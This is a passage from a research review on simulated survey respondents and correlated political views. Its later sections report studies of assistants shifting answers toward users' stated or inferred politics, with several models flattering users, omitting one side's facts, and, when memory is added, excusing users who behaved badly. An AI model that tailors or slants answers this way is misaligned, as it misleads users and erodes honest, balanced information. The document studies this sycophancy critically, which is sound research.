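Every version reproduces the overall support on each question exactly, so a researcher who compared only those percentages would see no difference. Scoring individual answers would rank the last version highest, even though it is the worst guide to how the views go together.

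Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, generalise this to any number of possible answers. If a share pᵢ of people gives answer i and the model gives it with probability qᵢ, the expected accuracy is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. This can't exceed the largest pᵢ, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common answer. They suggest that training for accuracy therefore makes simulated groups too uniform.

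Their argument holds for training that rewards single correct answers. But in the first stage of training, a language model learns to assign probabilities to text, and the best forecast for a 70–30 split is 70–30. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) compared models at several stages of training on six World Values Survey questions from twelve countries. After the first stage, the spread of Llama 3.1 70B's answers (measured by standard deviation) was 122% of the human level. Training it to follow instructions reduced this to 59% but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the pursuit of accuracy doesn't explain that loss well. It better explains what happened when Ziaei trained a descendant of the model on survey answers. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, while the spread fell from 64% to 50% of the human level overall and to 11% for Nigeria.

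### Personas that follow the party line

Bang and colleagues measured the links between issues directly. They gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. One survey covered the control group of an op-ed experiment, with 14 questions on climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey, with 12 questions from five domains, and a survey on federal spending in five domains. In the table, 1 is the human level.

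| Model and survey | Correlation between domains | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, op-ed issues | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, federal spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 26B, op-ed issues | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
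| Gemma 4 26B, federal spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, op-ed issues | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

In the simulated populations, views on issues in different domains were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Two samples of real people differed by no more than about 8% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

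The average correlation between views in the 2014 survey of Americans was 0.14, which means that one view correctly predicts a person's side on another issue 54% of the time. If the correlation were 4.6 times as strong, or 0.64, the success rate would be 72%. A preference model tested on a population with the stronger correlation would therefore seem much better at inferring people's views than it would be with real Americans.

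The ratios probably understate the excess. Bang and colleagues averaged the sizes of the correlations and ignored their signs, so chance correlations between unrelated questions count as links. Even answers drawn with no links between questions scored between 0.16 and 0.40 of the human level. This noise raises both the human and simulated figures, which pulls their ratio towards 1.

Exaggerating party differences is enough to produce much of the excess. For two similar issues, party's contribution to their correlation equals the share of variance that party explains, which was about 0.03 in Baldassarri and Gelman's data. Multiplying that share by 2.5 to 7.6 raises the contribution to between 0.07 and 0.22. The top of that range exceeds 0.15, the average correlation they found between issues from all sources, including party.

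Party explains only part of the excess correlation. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that each party's percentages on each question matched the real ones. On the op-ed issues, this lowered the correlation between domains from 1.73 to 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and from 2.80 to 2.03 for Gemma. The remaining excess must come from differences within parties, and the stated ideology is the likely cause. If a model makes "liberal" Democrats liberal on everything and "moderate" ones moderate on everything, issues will still correlate too strongly within the party.

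GPT-6.1 Sol linked views most tightly, but the researchers tested it on only one survey. It also answered all of a persona's questions in one call, while the other models answered each question separately. GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, much as philosophers who had just refused to push the man were less willing to divert the trolley. The difference could come from the model or from how the researchers questioned it, so it's weak evidence that stronger models link views more tightly.

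### Why randomness is a poor remedy

A simple way to weaken the correlations is to make the answers more random, for example by raising the sampling temperature, which increases the probability of unlikely answers. The added randomness weakens correlations in the same way that people's careless answers do.

Suppose that real people's settled positions on two issues correlate at 0.2 and each question has a reliability of 0.76, so their answers correlate at about 0.15 (0.2 × 0.76). A model's simulated people have settled positions that correlate at 0.4. Adding noise to their answers until the reliability drops to 0.38 would lower the correlation between answers to about 0.15, matching that of real people. But the simulated answers would be only half as reliable as real ones, and the settled positions behind them would still correlate at 0.4.

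Bang and colleagues found almost exactly this with Qwen. They tried raising the temperature, instructing the model to avoid stereotypes and giving the personas invented life stories. With these remedies, the personas' test-retest reliability on the op-ed issues was 33% to 59% of real respondents'. When asked again ten days later, real respondents moved to the opposite side of a question in 8.1% of cases, while these personas did so in 15% to 18%. A researcher who surveyed the personas twice would therefore overestimate how often people change their minds.

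Making the personas consistent again brought the excess correlation back. Bang and colleagues calculated the distance between the simulated and human tables of correlations. Two human samples were 1.10 apart. The noisy personas were 1.46 to 1.87 from the human table, and this rose to between 2.24 and 2.54 after the researchers made them answer about as consistently as people.

### Stable differences between simulated people

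The researchers' own remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives simulated people lasting differences that don't follow party. Each persona receives three kinds of trait at random:

- a level of political engagement
- priorities among six values, such as tradition and security
- departures from the usual views of people with similar politics, such as being "noticeably more conservative" on taxes

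Less engaged personas depart more often from their side's usual views, and the most engaged have no stated departures.

The method then makes each persona more consistent by raising the probability of each answer to a power of about 6.7 and rescaling. If one answer has a 60% chance and the other 40%, the 60% becomes 94%. Finally, the method adjusts the answers so that the percentages in each party match published survey results. The method itself doesn't use any individual's survey answers, although the researchers used some when choosing the settings.

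On the op-ed issues, Qwen's new personas were 95% as reliable as people, and their views on different issues were 1.10 times as correlated as people's, compared with 1.06 for a second human sample. Their table of correlations was at a distance of 1.68 from the human table. Simulated people who were merely noisy came about as close, so the new personas have a clear advantage only when the methods are compared at the same reliability. At 90% of human reliability, the new personas came closest to the human correlations for both open models on all three surveys, closing between 18% and 66% of the gap between the best alternative and a second human sample.

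GPT-6.1 Sol gained less. The new personas did better than the ordinary ones when the researchers matched only the overall percentages (2.47 against 3.91, where lower is better), but worse when they matched each party's percentages (2.22 against 1.91). The method also has to name each domain in advance, because a stated departure on one domain doesn't lead the model to depart sensibly on others. This seriously limits its use for inferring unstated views, since someone has to specify the independence between issues that the model failed to learn.

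It also makes a doubtful assumption by stating no idiosyncratic opinions for the most engaged personas. Lauderdale and colleagues found that stable, idiosyncratic opinions made up about the same share of the variation among politically knowledgeable people as among others. Removing the link between engagement and departures brought both open models' correlations on the op-ed issues slightly closer to the human ones. On federal spending, however, it cut Qwen's correlations between domains from 91% to 58% of the human level, so the assumption helps in that case.

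### Comparing whole respondents

A simulation could reproduce the correlation between every pair of questions and still produce sets of answers that no real person would give. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compare complete sets of answers. For each real person, they find the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measure the distance between them. The *respondent coverage gap* is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the 95th percentile of the distances from each person to the nearest other real person. It is about 1 if the simulated respondents resemble people as closely as another human sample would, and higher if some people have no close simulated counterpart.

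The study used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Study. Within groups of people who shared up to eight characteristics, it compared 100 real respondents with 100 simulated ones. The six models answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers.

Other simulations used no language model. *Independent draws* pick each answer at random in the proportions found among real people, with no link between questions. A *Gaussian copula* adds those links by extending the idea behind the same-side formula to many questions. It draws each person's hidden positions from a joint bell curve, with correlations estimated from real answers, then divides each scale into answers so that every answer is as common as it is in the survey.

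| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | National Election Study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six language models, percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, as they answered | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six language models did worse than independent random draws, which ignored every link between views. Much of this shortfall came from wrong percentages on individual questions. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected those, all six did better than independent draws on both surveys, so the models' answers must have captured some of the real links between views.

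A coverage gap can be high whether the links are too tight or too loose. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced respondents who were unusually close to some real person but clustered around typical sets of answers, which left other people uncovered. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b instead produced combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the sample.

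The copula had a large advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they scored it on. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) shows how much this can matter. They scored simulated answers to a Lithuanian workplace survey from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced the percentages, correlations and other statistical properties of 263 employees' answers. A copula fitted to all those employees scored 0.927. One fitted only to people outside the simulated group scored 0.824, and the best of 47 language models scored 0.813. Even the second copula had some advantage, because it was fitted to employees in the comparison sample, while the language models had no one's answers to work from. The scores therefore understate how well the best language model did against it.

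*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an earlier audit of 37 language models on the same survey, reports a more worrying result for anyone training a preference model on simulated people. A statistical model trained on the simulated answers predicted real employees' scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone (an R² of −0.14), whereas the same kind of model trained on real people explained 28% of the variance. The simulated data also showed significant indirect links, from one attitude through a second to a third, on four of the seven paths where the employees' data showed none. The survey asks about work rather than morality or policy, but a preference model trained on invented links between policy views could fail in the same way.

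### Too much correlation or too little

Bang and colleagues found far too much correlation, yet other simulations produce too little. Both can happen with the same language model, because the correlation in a simulated population has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance among people with the same description + covariance between the averages for different descriptions

Covariance is correlation before adjusting for how much each answer varies. It has two parts, the covariance among people who share a description and the covariance of average answers across descriptions. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that asking each question separately pairs the answers at random among simulated people who share a description. This makes the first part zero, however well the model understands the issues. A party label affects the second part. If the model exaggerates how far the parties differ,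 their average answers are too far apart on every issue, and the total covariance can be too high even though the first part is zero.

If a model were given only each person's party, reproduced party differences exactly and answered every question separately, two typical issues would correlate at about 0.03 in its simulated public, a fifth of the level in Baldassarri and Gelman's data. If it exaggerated party differences until each issue correlated at 0.6 with party, two issues would correlate at 0.36, more than twice the level in their data.

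When Bang and colleagues drew answers independently from each party's true percentages, without a language model, the correlation between domains was 45% to 66% of the human level, and some of that was due to chance. They also tested personas made only of a general life story, with no party label in the prompt. Even after they matched each party's percentages, the correlations between domains for these personas were 46% to 93% of the human level.

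Including a model's earlier answers in the prompt restores some of the missing links between views. When Kumagae and Kaneko included all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three, coverage improved for all six models on both surveys, but never reached the copula's level. The Lithuanian audit is consistent with this. It tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a separate set of probabilities for each question, and 33 of the 47 ordinary language models reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model did. The decision models also received the descriptions in a different format and language, so answering each question separately may not fully explain their worse results.

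Keeping earlier answers in the conversation can also make a model's answers too strongly correlated. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 World Values Survey questions in a single conversation, without describing a person to simulate, and counted each repeat of the conversation as one respondent. One version of Mistral 7B came as close to the average American answers as some Western countries are to each other, but the overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, compared with about 1.66 among people. Llama 3 8B almost matched the human strength, at 1.70, but linked the wrong questions. Its table of correlations was 1.29 away from the American one, while no two countries were more than 0.95 apart.

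Some tests measure only the part of the covariance that comes from differences between groups. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, had models answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared a model given a group's description in its prompt with one trained on posts from online forums for each group. The trained model came closer to the human percentages on individual questions and the prompted one did slightly better on correlations, but neither reproduced the human pattern. They calculated the correlations across the ten groups' average answers, so the test shows whether groups that favour one position also favour another, but not whether individuals do.

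Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling each question's answers among the members of each group leaves this score unchanged, even though it destroys all the links between answers within the group. In their data, independent draws scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 that one half of the real respondents scored against the other half. A developer who relied on the score could approve a simulated population in which people's views were linked only through group membership.

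### Simulated philosophers

Labels other than party can also make simulated people too alike. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had seven language models answer as 277 professional philosophers, and found that the simulated philosophers disagreed with each other much less than the real ones do. They attribute part of the difference to the models answering as if specialists in a field held very similar views. Bang and colleagues report that the simulated philosophers' answers were also too strongly correlated across questions.

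A specialism could produce that correlation in the same way as a party label. If a model gives most philosophers of religion one set of positions and most other philosophers another, the answers to all the questions on which the two sets differ will correlate with each other. Shi and Haupt only partly reduced the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

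Relying on a group's most common answer can also erase a real link between views. In the PhilPapers survey, consequentialists were far more willing than other philosophers to push the man off the footbridge, but most members of both groups would refuse. A model that always gave the most common answer for a philosopher's moral theory would have everyone refuse, so its answers would show no connection between the theory and the verdict.

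## What assistants do with views they have inferred

A language model that exaggerates the links between views can mislead researchers who use it to simulate people. When the model is someone's assistant, the exaggeration may also change the answers that person gets. The user reveals an opinion or an identity, the model infers their position on another issue, and its answer on that issue shifts to fit the inferred position. Most studies control what the user reveals and measure how the answer shifts. Fewer check what the model inferred, and very few test the model on an issue the user hasn't mentioned.

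Such shifts are a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Sycophancy is *opinion-based* when the model moves towards an opinion the user has stated. It is *identity-based* when the model infers an opinion from the user's group and moves towards that.

### Stated opinions and group profiles

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effects of a user's political identity and stated opinion. They asked 13 language models to comment on 450 short news items about US policy dilemmas, each with evidence for both the left-wing and right-wing positions. The items covered the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. The models saw each item alone, with a description of the user's political group, with a first-person opinion that gave no clue to who held it, or with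 both. The groups were nine types from a Pew Research Center classification, such as "Committed Conservatives". Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the group's side when they had only the description. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one signal tended to respond least to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76). The table shows the gap between a model's shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

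| Model | Group description only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's responses moved away from stated opinions. Kimi may have been arguing with them, since the prompt asked for commentary and placed the opinion beside the news item. A test using only stated opinions would have rated Kimi resistant to sycophancy, even though it was one of the models that responded most to group descriptions.

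When a prompt included both the user's political group and an opinion the user had expressed, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, and always well below the sum of the two separate shifts. When the two signals conflicted, models sometimes followed the opinion typical of the group instead of the one the user had expressed. For a Committed Conservative who expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right by 6.9 and 6.8 points. The judges agreed less about these comments than about the others, so the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

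The group descriptions, which Fu and colleagues condensed from Pew's reports, contained a political profile as well as demographics, so the models may have had less to infer than the term "identity label" suggests. In the prompt, Fu and colleagues also told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which could have served as a request to tailor the comment. A user who only mentions being a Republican might see a smaller shift.

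*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used plainer biographies to test ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the user's stated ideology, race, gender, age and education. Among the eight models in this part of the analysis, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. The other characteristics made little difference, so the models mostly responded to users' stated politics and inferred little from demographics.

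Even a stated ideology is weak grounds for assuming a person's position on a particular issue. According to survey figures from Lauderdale and colleagues, someone who knew an American's exact place on the left-right scale would correctly predict their side on a typical issue only about 62% of the time.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models the same policy questions in each side's vocabulary, for example about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. The models needn't have inferred anything about the user, because a loaded term can influence an answer directly.

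### Adapting to the issue under discussion

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six assistants in 7,500 conversations with scripted users, a setup closer to ordinary use. In most conversations, the user revealed a position over several turns, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

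GPT-5.5 nearly always gave a view, and its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma 4 never gave a view. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined about three quarters of the time, but when it took a side, its average answer ranged from 0.09 to 8.21 across different groups of users. Counting refusals as neutral answers and averaging them with the rest would have hidden most of these differences.

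How far the assistants adapted depended on the topic. All six agreed with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. On climate change, four gave strong sceptics almost the same answer as people who fully accepted the science. Grok 4.3's answers averaged 6.78 for the sceptics and 8.35 for the others, on a scale where 10 was the scientific consensus. So the assistants can adapt to a user's politics, but their training or their developers' rules seem to limit this on some subjects.

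These findings may not hold for later versions. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers on abortion to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 when it took a position. In July, Grok 4.3's averages for the same scripted users were below 5.

### Carrying a view to another issue

In the abortion conversations, users had already stated their view, so the assistants didn't need to infer it. Timoneda therefore added a final question about whether people should "just have free access to guns". By then, all six assistants had also placed the users on a scale from conservative to liberal, putting them further to the left the more they favoured legal abortion. Timoneda calls these placements correct, but the scripted users had no politics beyond their view of abortion. The placements therefore show that the assistants inferred users' politics, but can't show whether they would be right about a real person.

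Only Grok's answers on guns moved towards the side that usually goes with the user's view of abortion. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.08 for strong opponents of abortion and 4.46 for strong supporters of abortion rights. That gap is about a third as large as the one in Grok's answers on abortion. Grok said "Yes" to free access in 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion and never to supporters of abortion rights.

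The size of the effect depends on which model scored the answers. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Grok's answers moved by 0.43 points for each of the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. With Claude Opus 4.8, they moved by 0.11 points, which could be chance. Grok gave many one-word answers, which the two judges scored differently.

The other assistants provide mixed evidence against carry-over. GPT-5.5 is the most informative case because it adapted strongly on abortion but gave everyone nearly the same answers on guns. Mistral's answers on guns hardly varied either. DeepSeek's estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Grok's, and Gemma refused to answer. The gun question may also have left little room for a shift, since many supporters of gun rights would reject completely free access. But asking the assistants to describe the user's politics shortly beforehand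 should have made carry-over more likely than in an ordinary chat.

An assistant's memory keeps details about a user between conversations, so views expressed in one chat could affect answers in many later ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT left-leaning or right-leaning views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They stored the views either through the memory feature or as custom instructions, which the user writes and ChatGPT applies to every chat. In new chats, they asked eight questions about other subjects. Neither set of instructions mentioned immigration or the climate, but when asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT proposed finishing the border barriers when it had the right-leaning instructions and investing in clean energy when it had the left-leaning ones.

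That looks like inference from one issue to another, but the evidence is thin. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per set-up, and ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts even when the set-up is the same. They also measured how many words the answers had in common. The two right-leaning set-ups scored 0.23 with each other and 0.24 to 0.25 with the left-leaning ones, so by this measure they were no more similar to each other than to the left-leaning set-ups. Answers about the effects of climate change differed little between set-ups.

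ChatGPT's memory feature saved support for diversity programmes after a single message, but 20 messages opposing them had no effect until the researchers told it to remember. This happened with one account on each side, so it may not be typical.

### Real conversation histories

Real users reveal their politics less clearly. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 queries each on topics from coursework to cooking. Two models then used each student's history to describe their political views. By the students' own judgement, Claude Sonnet 4's descriptions were somewhat accurate for 45% of them and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%. The models sometimes declined to guess.

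Each student also rated pairs of short policy explanations on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. A model had written one explanation in each pair with the student's history and the other without it. On average, adding the history didn't bring the explanations significantly closer to the students' views. It did so only where the model had described those views accurately. Where the description was very accurate, ratings of closeness were a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than with no description at all.

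Some of that rise may reflect existing agreement rather than adaptation. Students whose politics are close to a model's usual outlook might find the model's description of them accurate and also agree with its explanations, whether or not it had seen their history. The analysis adjusts for whether students were liberal, but not for whether those the model described accurately also preferred the explanations written without their history.

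Memory can also make a model more agreeable in general. When Jain and colleagues condensed the histories into memory profiles, three of five models became 16 to 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with users who had behaved badly in a personal conflict. How well a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference. An assistant with memory might therefore agree more with a user's political views without having inferred anything about those views.

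The studies differ in which steps they cover:

| Study | What the user reveals | Is the inference checked? | Is the answer about an issue the user hasn't raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A group profile, an opinion, or both | No | Only when the user gives just a profile |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Ideology and demographics | No | Yes, but the user has stated no specific view |
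| Timoneda | Views on one topic | Yes, as a place on a political scale | Only in the question on guns |
| Karadal and Keküllüoğlu | Views on four issues | No | Yes |
| Jain and colleagues | Two weeks of ordinary use | Yes, by the users | Not separated |

There is plenty of evidence that models adapt to a view or an ideology the user has stated. The only direct evidence on whether they carry a stated view over to a different issue is one question about guns and one small comparison of ChatGPT accounts. Both used invented people, so neither could test whether the user really held the carried-over view.

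### Whether to act on a guess

When two views have a latent correlation of 0.2, one predicts the other correctly 56% of the time. An assistant that guesses a user's positions on ten issues they have never mentioned, with 56% accuracy on each, will get 4.4 wrong on average, compared with five for coin tosses. If the mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right for about three users in a thousand. Even at 69%, the rate at which one of a state legislator's views predicts another, it would get about three wrong.

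An assistant might still guess a person's views to decide what to include in an answer, since it has to leave most things out. A summary of a new budget, for example, is more useful if it starts with what the reader cares about. But relevance depends mainly on people's circumstances and interests, and an assistant can learn that someone follows gun law without guessing which side they are on. It needs to know their side mostly when they want help arguing for it, and then they will usually tell it.

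Guessing also lets an assistant ask fewer questions, and few people would put up with a questionnaire before getting help. But asking directly tells the assistant much more than another inference would, because people's earlier answers on an issue are a far better guide to their views on it than their answers on other issues. An assistant could ask only when the answer would change what it does.

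The case for inference is stronger in collective decisions. A city might put hundreds of proposals to its residents, most of whom have time for only a few. If a model estimated the missing votes, the city could count people whom the process would otherwise ignore. Individual mistakes would partly cancel out, but perhaps not enough to make the total accurate. If 60% of residents favour a proposal and the model is right about 56% of the people on each side, estimated support will be 51%. If it is right about 56% of supporters but 70% of opponents, the estimate will be 46%, and the proposal will fail. Residents would need to be able to see and correct their estimated votes, and those with unusual combinations of views would have the most to correct.

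The most obvious objection to guessing is that it stereotypes people, as Kimi did with the conservative who had expressed a left-leaning opinion. A defender could reply that an assistant that infers nothing still assumes everyone resembles the average user its developer had in mind. A guess based on someone's stated views is also more specific to them than one based on their age or race. These are reasonable arguments for guessing when the assistant knows nothing better, but they don't justify overriding what the user has said.

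A correct guess can still do harm if it makes the answer one-sided. In Fu and colleagues' study, the judges found that 9% of comments left out one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user. This rose to 20% when the model was given a group description and 28% when it was given a stated opinion. The user would have no way to notice the omission. An assistant could instead use its guess to broaden the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that models should recognise a user's political views and introduce other perspectives where appropriate. That might well be better, but the assistant would still be using a guess to decide which arguments a person needs to hear.

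Another objection concerns privacy. Someone who mentions their view of abortion hasn't agreed to let a company work out how they vote, and a stored profile could reach an employer or a hacker. Developers can reply that users can read and delete what an assistant remembers, but this only covers views the assistant has written down. If ChatGPT drew a broader political conclusion from the views in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's accounts, it may have done so only while writing each answer, in which case a user couldn't inspect or correct that conclusion.

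### Developers' rules

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, covers political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". It also tells models not to change their stance just to agree with a user. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude models to give balanced information on political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on them. It also asks them to interpret what users want neither too literally nor too liberally.

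As Timoneda points out, neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's 2025 post on political even-handedness explains how to treat a user whose politics the assistant has inferred. The omission matters because even-handedness could mean giving everyone the same answer or adjusting answers equally for both sides. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion clearly fail the first standard but come close to the second. Without information about the user, its first answers averaged 6.79, so they moved about 1.6 points towards strong liberals and 2 points towards strong conservatives.

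The developers' published tests can't show whether two people who ask the same question get different answers. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts with five different slants, while Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both approaches vary the request but not the user, and both stop after one reply.

### Inferred opinions in European law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A company can often rely on its legitimate interests or the needs of a contract to process ordinary personal data, but neither is enough for data revealing political opinions.

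Article 9 of the GDPR also covers inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can count as processing data about their sexual orientation, because readers can infer the orientation from the name. Article 9 protects political opinions in the same way. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it, so a developer can't avoid the rule by arguing that its guesses are often wrong.

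Austria's postal service did something closer to what a preference model does. It used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, and one man objected to the party it had linked him with. The Austrian courts treated such estimates as data about political opinions. The man sought compensation, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in his case that a breach of the regulation doesn't by itself entitle anyone to money. Claimants have to show that they suffered damage, though it need not be serious.

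On this reading, a stored note that a user probably supports a carbon tax is protected data, even if the user has only ever talked about guns. Typing an opinion into a chat isn't explicit consent to a political profile, since consent must be for a specific purpose. It is less clear how the rules apply to a leaning that a model infers for a single reply and never stores. People have the right to see the data an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected, but they would struggle to use these rights against an inference that leaves no record.
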